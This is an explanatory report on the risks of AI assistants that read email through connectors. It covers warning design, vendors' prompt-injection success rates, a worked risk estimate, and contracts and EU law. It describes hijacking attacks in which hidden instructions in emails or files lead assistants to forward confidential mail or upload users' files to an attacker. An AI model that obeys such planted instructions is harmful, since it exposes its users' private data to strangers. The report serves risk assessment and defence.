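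Google later redesigned Chrome's certificate warning, making the safe choice prominent and the risky one harder to find. Felt and colleagues reported in 2015 that nearly 30% more users stayed safe, although the new wording failed to make people understand the threat. Vendors can therefore protect people who don't understand a warning by making the safe choice the easy one.

*Safety Nudges* (2026) tested a tool that warned chatbot users about risks as they talked. Participants found warnings most helpful when they identified a specific problem and were proportionate to the stakes. Thirteen participants described at least one warning as wrong, irrelevant, overly cautious or inconsistent, and 13 complained that warnings were repetitive, interrupted them or came at a bad time. One wanted the tool to "highlight what part is a hallucination".

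### Office macros: from a prompt to a block

Microsoft relied on warnings about macros for about 25 years before it changed the default. Macros are small programs stored in documents, and criminals were using them to spread viruses in the 1990s. Office 97 asked users who opened a file containing macros whether to enable them. From Office 2010, Office disabled the macros and displayed a yellow bar that said so, with an "Enable Content" button.

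Attackers learned to write documents that told readers to click the button. Typically, they included a picture saying that the text was protected or came from a newer version of Word, and that the reader had to enable content to see it. The warning was accurate and appeared at the right moment, but the sender could give the employee a harmless explanation for it, and the employee wanted to read the invoice.

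In 2016 Microsoft gave administrators a policy that blocked macros in files from the internet, with no button to override it. Companies had to turn it on, and those that didn't know about it kept the yellow bar. In February 2022 Microsoft announced that blocking would become the default in Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Access and Visio on Windows. Office would check the mark that Windows puts on files from the internet and show a red bar without the "Enable Content" button. Someone who needed the macro could still remove the mark in the file's properties.

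The change reached the first users in April 2022. Microsoft withdrew it in early July after feedback from customers, and resumed the rollout later that month. Proofpoint, an email security company, reported that attackers' use of macro-enabled attachments had already fallen by about 66% between October 2021 and June 2022. Over the same period, campaigns using container files, such as ISO and RAR, or Windows shortcut files rose by nearly 175%.

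The period Proofpoint measured ended before the full rollout, so attackers were probably reacting to Microsoft's announcements as much as to the block itself. The figures count what attackers sent, not how many computers they infected. Attackers had also found other file types, so the figures don't show that email became safer overall. They do show a large change in attackers' behaviour after years in which macros had remained popular despite a warning prompt, and that change did not depend on employees getting better at reading warnings.

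Vendors can't copy this for everything a connector reads, because most people need to read their emails, while few need macros from strangers. It would work better for sending. A vendor could stop the assistant from writing to any address the user has never contacted, and let an administrator lift the limit for a sales team. Other ways to send data out would stay open, as other file types did after Microsoft's change, but the simplest one would be closed for people who will never open the settings.

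### Testing connector warnings

The warnings that worked best were specific about the problem in front of the user, appeared when the user could still prevent harm, and offered a safe way to continue. The table shows how well the main connector warnings meet these three criteria.

| Warning | Specific? | Timely? | Safe alternative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect only to servers from trusted organisations | Partly. It concerns the supplier but identifies no fault. | Yes for a malicious server, no for an email that arrives later. | Partly. Users can choose a reviewed connector, but that doesn't make the mail safe. |
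| OpenAI's "Elevated Risk" label | No. It gives a general risk without a sign of attack. | Only when the user turns on the feature. | The user can leave the feature off. |
| Tick box for a custom MCP server | No. Every custom server gets a warning. | Yes for choosing the server, no for later changes or content. | The user can cancel. |
| Approval prompt before sending an email | Yes about the action, usually not about why it might be dangerous. | Yes, if the settings make it appear. | The user can refuse or send the message themselves. |
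| Google's warning about detected malicious content | Yes, if Gemini detects the content. | Yes, before the user relies on the answer. | Yes. Gemini can leave the content out. |

The trusted-source warning fails all three tests for a malicious email. It appears weeks or months before the email arrives, cannot refer to it, and leaves the user no option except disconnecting the mailbox. Google's warning passes all three tests but appears only when Google's software has detected the attack.

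The approval prompt before sending is the check vendors could improve most easily. A prompt that read "This message contains text from your contracts folder and goes to an address you have never written to" would give the employee a reason to stop. It could also make the safe choice, "Save as draft", a large button and require an extra step to send. Vendors would have to reserve this prompt for unusual messages, because employees who saw it before every reply would soon stop reading it.

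## Looking for the risk assessment behind the warning

Some attacks will get past even a well-designed prompt, so somebody has to do a risk assessment that estimates how many attacks will reach the employee and how much harm the successful ones would do. A vendor that has done this for its email connector may have good reason to include a warning among its safeguards. Without an assessment, the vendor is leaving the estimate to users, who have no way of making it.

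### What an assessment would contain

An assessor would start by listing the ways an attacker's text can reach the assistant. For a mailbox, these include a stranger's email, an enquiry forwarded by a colleague, a calendar invitation, a shared file, and anything an earlier attack left in the assistant's memory. Each one needs an attack success rate, the share of test attempts that achieve their aim. The test would have to use realistic messages and the connector's actual tools and default settings, because an attacker can do less with an assistant that can only read mail than with one that can send it.

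The assessor would then look at the harm. The newsletter's hidden line wasted a minute of the employee's time, but an attacker who obtains a password-reset email could take over another account. Anthropic's engineers also divide an agent's risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage it could do. Anthropic reports that better models and safeguards have steadily lowered the likelihood, while the possible damage grows as people give agents more access. A vendor could therefore publish better success rates every few months and still sell a riskier connector if it added a send tool.

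Next, the assessment lists the controls and estimates how much risk each one removes. It should name the person who accepted the residual risk and the test that person applied. The test could be a number, such as less than one theft a year per 100,000 connected mailboxes, or a comparison, such as no more danger than when an employee reads the same mail unaided. Without a test, nobody can tell whether a later change, such as making Auto mode the default, should have reopened the decision.

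### Anthropic's success rates

AI companies publish most of their attack success rates in system cards, the documents describing their tests of a new model. Many of the rates come from Gray Swan, a security firm that runs contests and automated tests in which people and programs attack AI systems. On its Agent Red Teaming benchmark, about 0.1% of single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7. The rate rose to 5 to 6% when attackers had 100 attempts and could adjust each message based on earlier results. The higher rate is probably the better guide for a mailbox, since a stranger can send 100 emails at almost no cost.

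Later models did better. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) gives results from another Gray Swan benchmark, which covers indirect prompt injection. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 on 0.2% of single attempts and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Against Muse Spark, the most robust model from another company, they succeeded 16.5% of the time within 15 attempts.

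The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent failed in all 129 test scenarios. This is a strong result, but it doesn't show that attacks never succeed. A statistical rule of thumb is that if something happens in none of *n* independent trials, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*. With 129 scenarios, up to about 2.3% of similar ones could still be vulnerable.

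Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* gives an earlier figure of 1% for Claude Opus 4.5. This is the share of attack attempts that worked, not the chance that someone with 100 tries succeeds. The attacking program combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Anthropic's chart shows a value of 1.4%, with about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts per bar, so roughly 30 to 45 attacks got through. They could all have come from one weak environment or from dozens. Without the added safeguards, 8.0% of attacks worked. Anthropic wrote that a 1% rate "still represents meaningful risk".

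On a Gray Swan benchmark, the same model looked much weaker. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports attack success rates of 4.7% on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. Part of the gap exists because Gray Swan measures the chance that at least one attempt works. The attacks and safeguards probably differed too.

The risk of a successful attack depends on the setting as well as the model. The technology news site VentureBeat reports that all 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model operated programs through their screens and menus without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of a breach by the 200th attempt was 78.6%. Safeguards lowered the chance of a breach by the 200th attempt to 57.1%.

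An administrator can't tell from Anthropic's test categories where a Gmail connector falls between these extremes. VentureBeat compared the vendors' safety documents in June 2026 and listed four settings in which Anthropic tests for injection: tool use, coding, computer use and browser use. The tool-use rate is the closest match, since a connector is a kind of tool, and that test may well include mail tools. However, none of the four categories is specifically for text that arrives through Gmail or a calendar. Anthropic's example in its browser post is an email that hides instructions in white text and tells Claude to forward anything marked "confidential", but in that example Claude reads the mail in a browser.

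### OpenAI's tests on mail

OpenAI had a test called "Connectors". In VentureBeat's comparison, it was the only injection test for GPT-5.5, and it used known attacks and produced a single score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, explains that the company has dropped the test because recent models "saturated" it, meaning that their scores are too high to distinguish between them. That is a fair reason to stop using it to compare models, but customers lost the only rate labeled "connectors".

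OpenAI now relies on GPT-Red, a program it trains to find attacks that work. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), indirect attacks by GPT-Red succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of such attacks, so 0.21% succeeded. These averages may understate the risk, because an attacker will use the technique that works best. One technique, called Fake Chain-of-Thought, worked more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, and OpenAI describes its success rate against Sol only as below 10%.

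On 29 September OpenAI added an appendix on dots to the Astra card. Dots are agents that run continuously and handle a user's email, Slack and other services. The appendix describes the most relevant published test for an email connector. In each of 100 runs, a dot received 500 simulated emails, including 166 attacks that GPT-Red had written with realistic sender names. The attacks were designed to make the dot disclose private information, forward mail or divert payments. GPT-Red had information about the dot's tools and the rules for when the dot must ask the user. None of the 16,600 attack emails succeeded.

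In a harder variant, GPT-Red repeatedly rewrote a single email, using the dot's responses to improve it. None of its 2,638 valid attempts succeeded.

If the emails were independent, 16,600 failures would suggest a true success rate below about 0.02%, by the rule of thumb above. But they came in 100 batches from one attacking program. If we count batches instead, the same rule only shows that fewer than about 3% of such batches would contain a success. OpenAI also used GPT-Red to train Astra, so someone who writes attacks differently might do better.

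OpenAI also had people attack dots through email, calendar, shopping and business tasks, often by posing as colleagues or other services. The dots resisted malicious attachments and hidden instructions, and attempts to add outsiders to internal meetings failed. But the testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and when they asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed its confirmation rules and retested some scenarios. It acknowledges that vulnerabilities remain, but considers the launch appropriate because exploiting them typically took a lot of preparation and either very permissive prompts or advanced techniques across several services.

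These results apply only partly to someone who connects Gmail to ordinary ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote a special confirmation policy for dots, and a ChatGPT user may have chosen "Allow all actions".

Data can also leak without an attacker's message. OpenAI tested Astra in workplace programs, including email, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions. Data leaked in 4.5% of the tests for this problem with the usual confirmation policy and 4.3% without it. The policy therefore made no real difference for Astra, although it had considerably reduced this kind of leak for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI made the tasks deliberately difficult, so real use should produce fewer leaks.

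A little outside evidence on mail comes from a public challenge to hijack an email assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6, in which about 6,000 attempts failed. Willison (2026), commenting on the challenge, accepts that the vendors' training makes attacks much harder. He still advises against using such a system where an attack could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might get through.

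The table collects the main figures. A row describes one test, and rates from different tests are not directly comparable.

| Model | Test | One attempt, or average | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan | 4.7% | 63% within 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic's browser test, with safeguards | 1.4% of attacks | 100 tries per environment |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Gray Swan | About 0.1% | 5 to 6% after 100 |
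| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, indirect injection | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 3.77% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's indirect attacks | 0.21% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, indirect injection | | 8.5% within 15 |
| Dots, running on GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's simulated mailbox | 0 of 16,600 | 0 of 2,638 rewritten emails |

### One message to 2,000 mailboxes

Suppose an attacker sends one message with hidden instructions to each of 2,000 mailboxes, about as many as ten firms the size of the surveying firm would have. The assistants read 30% of the messages, or 600, and the attack works 0.1% of the time, roughly the single-attempt rate for Opus 4.7. The expected number of successes is 600 × 0.001, or 0.6. If the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.999^600, or about 45%.

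The answer depends heavily on which published rate goes into the calculation.

| Success rate | Basis | Expected successes | Chance of at least one, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.018% | Upper limit from the 16,600 emails to dots | 0.11 | 10% |
| 0.1% | Opus 4.7, single attempts | 0.6 | 45% |
| 0.2% | Opus 5, single attempts | 1.2 | 70% |
| 3.77% | GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's indirect attacks | 23 | Almost certain |

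The 30% is invented, and an attacker can raise the real share by writing messages that look as if they need a reply, which the assistant is more likely to open. If every user had set up a task that runs on each new email, the assistants would read all 2,000 messages, and at a 0.1% success rate per message, the chance of at least one success would rise to 86%.

The attempts wouldn't be independent, because the attacker sends the same text to many copies of the same model. If one of 1,000 possible attack messages always works and the rest never do, the average success rate is 0.1%. An attacker who picks one at random and sends it to everybody has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hijacking all 600 assistants that read it, and otherwise hijacks none. The expected number of hijacked assistants is still 0.6, but the chance of hijacking at least one is 0.1%, compared with 45% if the attempts were independent.

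Real attackers can open their own account with the same assistant, try messages until one works reliably, and send only that one instead of picking at random. The average rate is then a poor guide to what will happen. Vendors can limit some of the damage because their monitors can start blocking a message once they recognise it. A spam filter may also stop 2,000 identical emails.

Repeated attacks in the benchmark also succeed less often than they would if attempts were independent. Opus 4.5's single-attempt success rate of 4.7% would then grow to 99% within 100 attempts, but Gray Swan measured 63%. Opus 5's 0.2% would grow to 3.0% within 15 attempts, but the measured figure was 2.0%. Some test scenarios are evidently much harder to attack than others, so repeated attempts on a hard one add little. A company can't tell from the average whether its own mailboxes resemble the hard scenarios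 or the easy ones.

A benchmark rate may overstate the risk from ordinary mail, because Gray Swan selects attacks that have worked in its contests. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that it had not yet seen attackers adopt prompt injection on a significant scale, but that was a year ago. The rate may also understate the risk from a determined attacker, who can tailor a message to one connector and one victim. Results for the same model also vary between tests. Schneier's post gives 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, while OpenAI's card gives 27.0%, probably because the two used different sets of attacks. TechRepublic rightly cautions that OpenAI's percentages don't give the probability of a breach in real use.

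Closing the outward channel would not change the attack's success rate, so the attacker would still hijack 0.6 assistants on average. But stealing data would now require the user to click a link containing it. If 5% of users clicked, the expected number of thefts would be 0.03.

This holds only if vendors close the channel completely. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude Cowork could reach only approved addresses, including Anthropic's own service. An outside researcher's malicious file contained the attacker's key for that service, and Claude used the key to upload the user's files to the attacker's account. The network restriction had worked as designed. Anthropic fixed this by rejecting any key other than the session's own, and concluded that approving an address also approves everything a program can do there.

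OpenAI lets enterprise administrators set a narrower limit, called Parameter Constraints. They can restrict the assistant to emailing approved domains and sharing Drive files within the company's own domain. This prevents an injected instruction from making the assistant email anyone outside the approved domains, but it also prevents the assistant from answering a new customer.

An approval prompt falls between an open channel and a closed one. In Yan's study, people who had to approve everything the assistant did approved 40% of the actions they hadn't requested. If users did the same here, and every hijacked assistant tried to steal data, the four arrangements would compare as follows.

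| Arrangement | Expected hijackings | Expected thefts |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant sends without asking | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The assistant asks, and users refuse every theft | 0.6 | 0 |
| The assistant asks, and users approve 40% | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| No outward channel, and 5% of users click a link | 0.6 | 0.03 |

The 0.24 figure is only an example, because Yan's study involved no attacker. But a vendor that assumes perfectly careful users would estimate the residual risk at zero, which is clearly too low.

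### Published, unpublished and undone

The next table shows whether the vendors' public documents contain each part of a risk assessment for an assistant that reads mail. "Unclear" means that the available descriptions don't give enough detail to tell.

| Part of the assessment | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes of attack | Present | Present | Partial: describes shared content and emails | Unclear |
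| Success rates on mail and calendar | Partial: simulated mail for dots, no calendar rate | Partial: rates for tool use, none specific to mail | Absent | Unclear |
| Harm from a success | Partial: examples, no estimate | Partial: examples, no estimate | Absent | Unclear |
| Controls | Present | Present | Present | Partial |
| Residual risk | Partial: admits some remains, gives no amount | Partial: a statement for browser use | Absent | Unclear |
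| Who accepted it, on what test | Partial: names the deciders for dots, no threshold | Absent for connectors | Absent | Unclear |

Google's marks come from its help page on malicious content and from VentureBeat's comparison, which lists no published injection test for Gemini. Google gives no figure for how much malicious content gets past Gemini's filter. Google's researchers may have published relevant tests in papers that a customer wouldn't find through the help centre.

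Microsoft's marks are the least certain. Its consumer guide for Copilot doesn't mention injection, but PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists several Microsoft defences, including spotlighting, which isolates untrusted text, and a detection service called Prompt Shields. Microsoft has also developed FIDES, which tracks where information came from and uses fixed rules to stop indirect injection. Fixed rules would be a better basis for a claim about residual risk than a model's judgement, but PYMNTS gives no rates, and its description doesn't establish whether FIDES protects Copilot users who connect Gmail.

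A vendor may have assessed the risk without publishing the assessment. OpenAI reported in 2025 that its testers had spent thousands of hours on prompt injection, but its post gives no success rates. Its whitepaper for enterprise customers says that training has "measurably increased resistance" to prompt injection, but doesn't include the measurement. OpenAI must have measured something to write that, and Google could hardly run its filter without testing it.

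Vendors can have good reasons for keeping details private. OpenAI publishes only a summary of its internal Safeguards Report on dots, partly because the full version contains information that could help attackers. This is a convincing reason to withhold the wording of an attack that still works, but a much less convincing one to withhold an overall success rate, which OpenAI and Anthropic already publish for other tests. Enterprise customers may be able to see more under a confidentiality agreement, but someone connecting a personal mailbox has no such option.

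It is also unclear who accepted the risk of injection. For dots, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and the company's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient. But the published summary mainly describes monitoring for misbehaviour by the model and for misuse in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI addresses injection separately, stating that the launch is appropriate given how hard the remaining weaknesses are to exploit, but it sets no threshold that a later test could fail.

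Anthropic has made such a decision for a whole model, judging in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview could do too much damage to be released. Anthropic's help pages on the Gmail connector describe no comparable decision about letting Claude send mail. Whether the companies' frontier safety frameworks should cover connectors is still an open policy question.

### Can the warning be part of an assessment?

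Critics charge that vendors publish a warning in place of an assessment. That is an overstatement for OpenAI's dots, because OpenAI tested them on thousands of malicious emails, had people attack them, changed the product in response and disclosed that weaknesses remain. The charge is better supported for the ordinary ChatGPT and Claude connectors, where customers have to infer the danger from tests of other products and settings. The public record shows that Google and Microsoft haven't given customers an assessment, though they may have unpublished ones.

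Even when vendors have run the tests, the results are rarely where people need them. An administrator deciding whether to enable Gmail in ChatGPT reads OpenAI's page on admin controls, which gives no success rates. The rates are in the Astra system card, a long technical document that also covers biological weapons and teenage users. The administrator would have to know that the appendix on dots exists and then judge how far it applies to Gmail.

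Defenders of these warnings can reply that a warning is a legitimate control within a risk assessment. No vendor can remove every risk from a product that reads mail from strangers, and users control some things that vendors can't, such as whether to connect a mailbox full of medical letters.

This reply holds if the vendor is realistic about how much the warning reduces risk. Such a vendor will state the risk that remains when some users approve without reading and others connect whatever looks convenient, whereas one using the warning as a disclaimer will only describe what careful users should do. A realistic estimate would assume only a modest reduction in the risk from malicious servers, since 15 of the 20 participants in *Beyond the Protocol* chose at least one, and no reduction in the risk from a malicious email sent by a stranger.

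None of the four vendors publishes such a figure for an email connector. OpenAI's work on dots comes closest, because its testers included broad and permissive requests, and even dots told never to ask permission, which is how some people will use the product. But OpenAI gives the result in words rather than numbers, and it reassures readers partly by noting that the remaining attacks often needed "highly permissive prompts". Users of an agent that works on open-ended goals will probably write such prompts quite often. OpenAI could answer the question by publishing the success rate for permissive prompts next to the rate for careful ones.

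Until vendors do this, a company can run a small test if its contract with the vendor permits it. It could set up a few test mailboxes with the same connector settings as its employees' accounts and send them emails containing a harmless hidden instruction, such as to include a particular word in every summary. Staff would then ask the assistant their usual questions and count how often the word appears. By the rule of thumb, 300 attempts without a success would suggest a success rate below about 1%, and 3,000 would suggest a rate below 0.1%. Models may follow a harmless instruction more readily than one to steal data, so the test could overstate the danger of theft. It would also miss attacks cleverer than those the company's staff can write.

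## What contracts, safety standards and the law say about warnings

If a hidden instruction causes a loss, the contract with the vendor is the first place to look for who pays, but some laws override what the customer agreed to.

Suppose a retired teacher in Ireland pays the equivalent of $20 a month for an assistant connected to her Gmail, and an Irish surveying firm pays $25 a month for each of its 200 employees. In both cases, an attacker's email gets past the safeguards, and the assistant forwards messages to the attacker. The attacker gets the teacher's medical letters and bank statements, and the financial details of 5,000 clients from the firm.

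### What the terms make the user responsible for

OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, make the trusted-source warning part of the contract. Customers agree to use apps "at your own risk". A sentence in capitals repeats the "know and trust" advice and adds that they must first review the application's terms and privacy policy, though reading Google's terms would not have protected the teacher.

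OpenAI also makes customers "solely responsible for the actions you take using Apps". The teacher could argue that she took no action, because the assistant forwarded her mail on a stranger's instruction. That argument is harder to make for dots and related agentic features, because OpenAI makes users responsible for what these agents do and share on their behalf. Users must also set limits and review the agents' actions and communications.

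Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service*, which cover customers outside Europe, make users responsible for all "Actions", meaning things Claude does for them, and put third-party integrations at the user's own risk. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover businesses, features that other companies supply through Claude "are not Services", so Anthropic isn't responsible for them. That exclusion fits a malicious connector well but fits the attack on the firm less well, because the connector delivered the mail correctly and Anthropic's own model followed the wrong person's instructions.

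A firm that builds its own connector takes on more responsibility. OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* make the developer responsible for the privacy and security of the interface that ChatGPT connects to.

Microsoft's position is less clear. Office Watch, a site about Microsoft's office software, interprets the consumer Copilot terms as making customers responsible for any action Copilot takes. The Next Web (2026) quoted an October 2025 version of the terms that described Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only" and said people should use it at their own risk. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft dismisses a trending Bing-era disclaimer*, Microsoft dismissed the entertainment wording as outdated, but a press statement doesn't by itself amend a contract.

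Few customers will have worked this out before connecting a mailbox. Birhane (2026) analysed the terms of six generative AI services from an EU consumer's point of view and notes that people do not understand such terms well, even though they are binding.

### How much a vendor would pay

Vendors also limit the amount they would owe. The last column of the table applies each limit to the invented prices.

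| Contract | Limit on the vendor's liability | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumers outside Europe | The greater of 12 months' payments and $100 | $240 |
| OpenAI, consumers in the EEA, Switzerland and UK | No fixed sum | Depends on the loss |
| Anthropic, consumers outside Europe | The greater of six months' payments and $100 | $120 |
| Anthropic, consumers in the EEA and Switzerland | The greater of six months' payments and €100, except where the law forbids a limit | About $120 |
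| OpenAI, businesses (May 2025 version) | 12 months' fees | $60,000 |
| Anthropic, businesses | 12 months' fees | $60,000 |
| Anthropic, businesses, beta features | The lesser of $1,000 and 12 months' fees | $1,000 |

Google and Microsoft also limit their liability to consumers. Google's US terms of May 2024 capped it at $200 or 12 months' fees, whichever was greater. The Microsoft Services Agreement, which also governs Copilot, has long limited customers to recovering one month's fee, or $10 for a free service.

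The firm's $60,000 comes to $12 per client, before legal fees and the cost of sending letters. OpenAI replaced the May 2025 business agreement at the start of 2026, but ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents, says the new one still ties the cap to twelve months of spending.

The 2025 agreement allowed claims for indirect losses if OpenAI broke its security or confidentiality commitments, but the overall cap still applied. Under its current terms, Anthropic promises to protect customers' content with at least reasonable care. The firm could therefore claim a breach of confidentiality, but the same cap would limit what it could recover.

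Claims by third parties could leave the firm worse off. Anthropic will defend the firm against such claims only if they concern intellectual property. The firm must defend Anthropic against claims related to data the firm provided, and the cap does not apply to this duty. If a client sued Anthropic over the stolen mail, Anthropic might ask the firm to pay. The firm could respond that its duty does not apply to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own breach of the contract or the law.

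Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* apply the low limit on beta features to any preview service. This matters for security because the limit would cover inference hooks while they remain in beta.

The teacher's legal options depend heavily on where she lives. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), for consumers outside Europe, require arbitration unless the customer opts out within 30 days, and they bar class actions. Few people would bring a case alone for $240. If she lives in Europe, OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* let her go to her local court, and OpenAI accepts responsibility for losses that its breach caused or that were reasonably foreseeable when she agreed to the terms. OpenAI has published articles about prompt injection, so it would struggle to call the theft unforeseeable. The warning might help her claim. But if she used the same account for paid tutoring, the $240 limit would apply,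 because OpenAI has separate terms for business use.

EU consumer law adds protection that no contract can remove. The 2019 Digital Content Directive entitles consumers to the level of security they can reasonably expect from a service of that kind. A supplier can offer less only by telling the consumer specifically which characteristic falls short and getting their separate, express acceptance when they make the contract. A line on a help page about trusted organisations would hardly meet that test. If the service falls short, consumers can have it fixed, get a lower price or end the contract. The directive leaves compensation to national law.

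A Canadian case also suggests that a company can't always rely on information the customer could have found elsewhere. In 2024, a British Columbia tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its website chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. Air Canada pointed out that another page gave the correct rule, but the tribunal saw no reason why he should have had to check one part of the website against another. The case did not involve connectors or attackers, and it does not bind European courts.

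### Design first, warnings last

Safety engineers deal with hazards in a settled order. ISO 12100, the international standard for machinery, tells designers to remove a hazard by design if they can, then to fit guards against what remains, and only then to rely on instructions and warnings. A manufacturer can't substitute a warning label for a feasible guard. ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices, uses the same order, and its 2019 edition also covers risks to data and system security.

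Neither standard covers an AI assistant, but the order is easy to apply to one. Removing the send tool, or limiting it to people the user has already written to, changes the design. Software that checks each action is a guard, and the trusted-source warning comes last. An approval prompt falls between a guard and a warning, because the software enforces the pause but a person decides whether to proceed.

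The comparison is imperfect because attackers, unlike saw blades, look for ways around a guard, so a designer can't remove the danger permanently. That makes warnings even less suitable, as the history of Office macros shows.

Anthropic applies a version of this order to other companies. Connectors in its directory for finance, law, medicine and insurance must not allow irreversible or high-consequence actions without the user's explicit confirmation. Its published list of high-risk fields does not include email, although a mailbox may hold material from all of them.

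US product liability law has a similar rule. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* summarises the law, though judges don't have to follow it. Under section 2, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. Comment l explains that warnings are not "a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design", and that a manufacturer should adopt a safer design, where one is reasonable, instead of a warning that leaves a significant risk. Its reasons are that warnings may not reach people, and that people may be inattentive or have little motivation to follow them.

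If the teacher lived in Ohio, her lawyer could point to OpenAI's Lockdown Mode as proof that a safer design exists. The vendor would reply that most customers want live web access, and a court would weigh the loss of that access against the added protection. But her claim might fail before the court reached this argument. Product liability mainly compensates for injuries and damaged property, and having letters copied is neither. Courts also disagree about whether software is a product. A federal judge in Florida let product claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies go ahead in May 2025, but that was an early ruling in a case about a teenager's death.

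The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, can act against a practice that causes substantial harm, even without physical injury, if consumers cannot reasonably avoid the harm and the benefits don't outweigh it. The vendor would argue that the teacher could have avoided the harm by not connecting Gmail, while she would argue that a warning about trusted servers gave her no reason to suspect her own mailbox.

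### Article 9(5) of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes the engineers' order a legal requirement. Under Article 9(5), a provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for the risks it can't eliminate, and finally provide information and, where appropriate, training. The provider must judge the remaining risk acceptable and consider what it can expect its customers to know.

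This duty covers only high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring, credit decisions or safety functions in regulated products. It doesn't cover an assistant that answers "what needs a reply today?" The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

The Act could still apply to the firm, for example if it used the assistant to rank job applicants from their emailed CVs. That use could be high-risk, and a company that puts a general-purpose assistant to a high-risk use can take on the provider's duties. An administrator can reduce this legal risk by not connecting the recruitment mailbox.

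### Product liability in the EU after 9 December 2026

The new EU Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. People can claim for harm from a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Software counts as a product even if customers only use it over the internet, so the directive can apply to ChatGPT and Claude. The older rules still cover products already on the market before that date, but a substantially modified product counts as new. Lawyers will probably argue about whether adding a new model or a new send tool is a substantial modification.

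A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts consider its instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use, and the effect of other products that people can be expected to connect to it. The directive's introductory recitals treat a lapse in concentration as foreseeable, which would matter if someone approved a bad action after dozens of harmless ones. According to the recitals, a warning can't by itself make an otherwise defective product safe. The manufacturer can't exclude its liability by contract, and it doesn't owe less because an attacker was involved. A court can reduce the award if the injured person was also at fault.

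The teacher's claim looks promising apart from the question of damage. The directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use professionally. Under the recitals, a privacy infringement alone does not trigger liability. She could claim if the attacker had made the assistant permanently delete her letters, but he copied them, so she probably can't. The firm can't claim in either case because the directive compensates only natural persons.

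### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for hardware and software, most of which apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to document a cybersecurity risk assessment, limit the ways an attacker can get in, and ship products with a secure default configuration. A regulator, as well as the customer's administrator, might then question a default that lets the assistant send mail without asking.

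The Act applies to a product such as a phone or desktop app, together with any remote processing that the manufacturer designed and the product needs in order to work. It probably covers the Claude or ChatGPT app on the teacher's phone and the servers behind it, but probably not an assistant that people can reach only through a website. Another company's remote connector would not count as part of the app just because the app can connect to it.

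Since 11 September 2026, the Act has required manufacturers to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that somebody is actively exploiting a vulnerability in their product. It defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and susceptibility to prompt injection seems to fit. But such reports usually describe specific faults, and a model's general tendency to follow instructions in emails is a different kind of weakness.

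### Data protection duties

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the most useful to both customers. Because the firm chose to connect its mailboxes, it is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. On a business plan, the vendor is normally a processor acting on the firm's behalf.

The firm must choose a processor that offers sufficient guarantees, apply security appropriate to the risk, and test that security regularly. Accepting a vendor's warning satisfies none of these duties. Sending a harmless hidden instruction to test mailboxes would help the firm meet the testing duty, and so would a note explaining why it left the send tool on. If the connector is likely to create a high risk for clients, the firm must also complete a data protection impact assessment before turning it on.

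The firm normally has 72 hours after discovering the theft to notify the regulator, and it must tell its clients if the risk to them is high. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring firms to notify the regulator only of high-risk breaches, so the firm should check which rule currently applies.

Clients can claim compensation from the firm, and from the vendor if it failed in its own duties. If both are responsible for the same damage, a client can recover all of it from either one. The $60,000 cap doesn't bind the clients, who never agreed to it, but it may limit what the firm can recover from the vendor. Under its *Data Processing Addendum*, OpenAI accepts liability for its subcontractors, subject to the limits in the main agreement.

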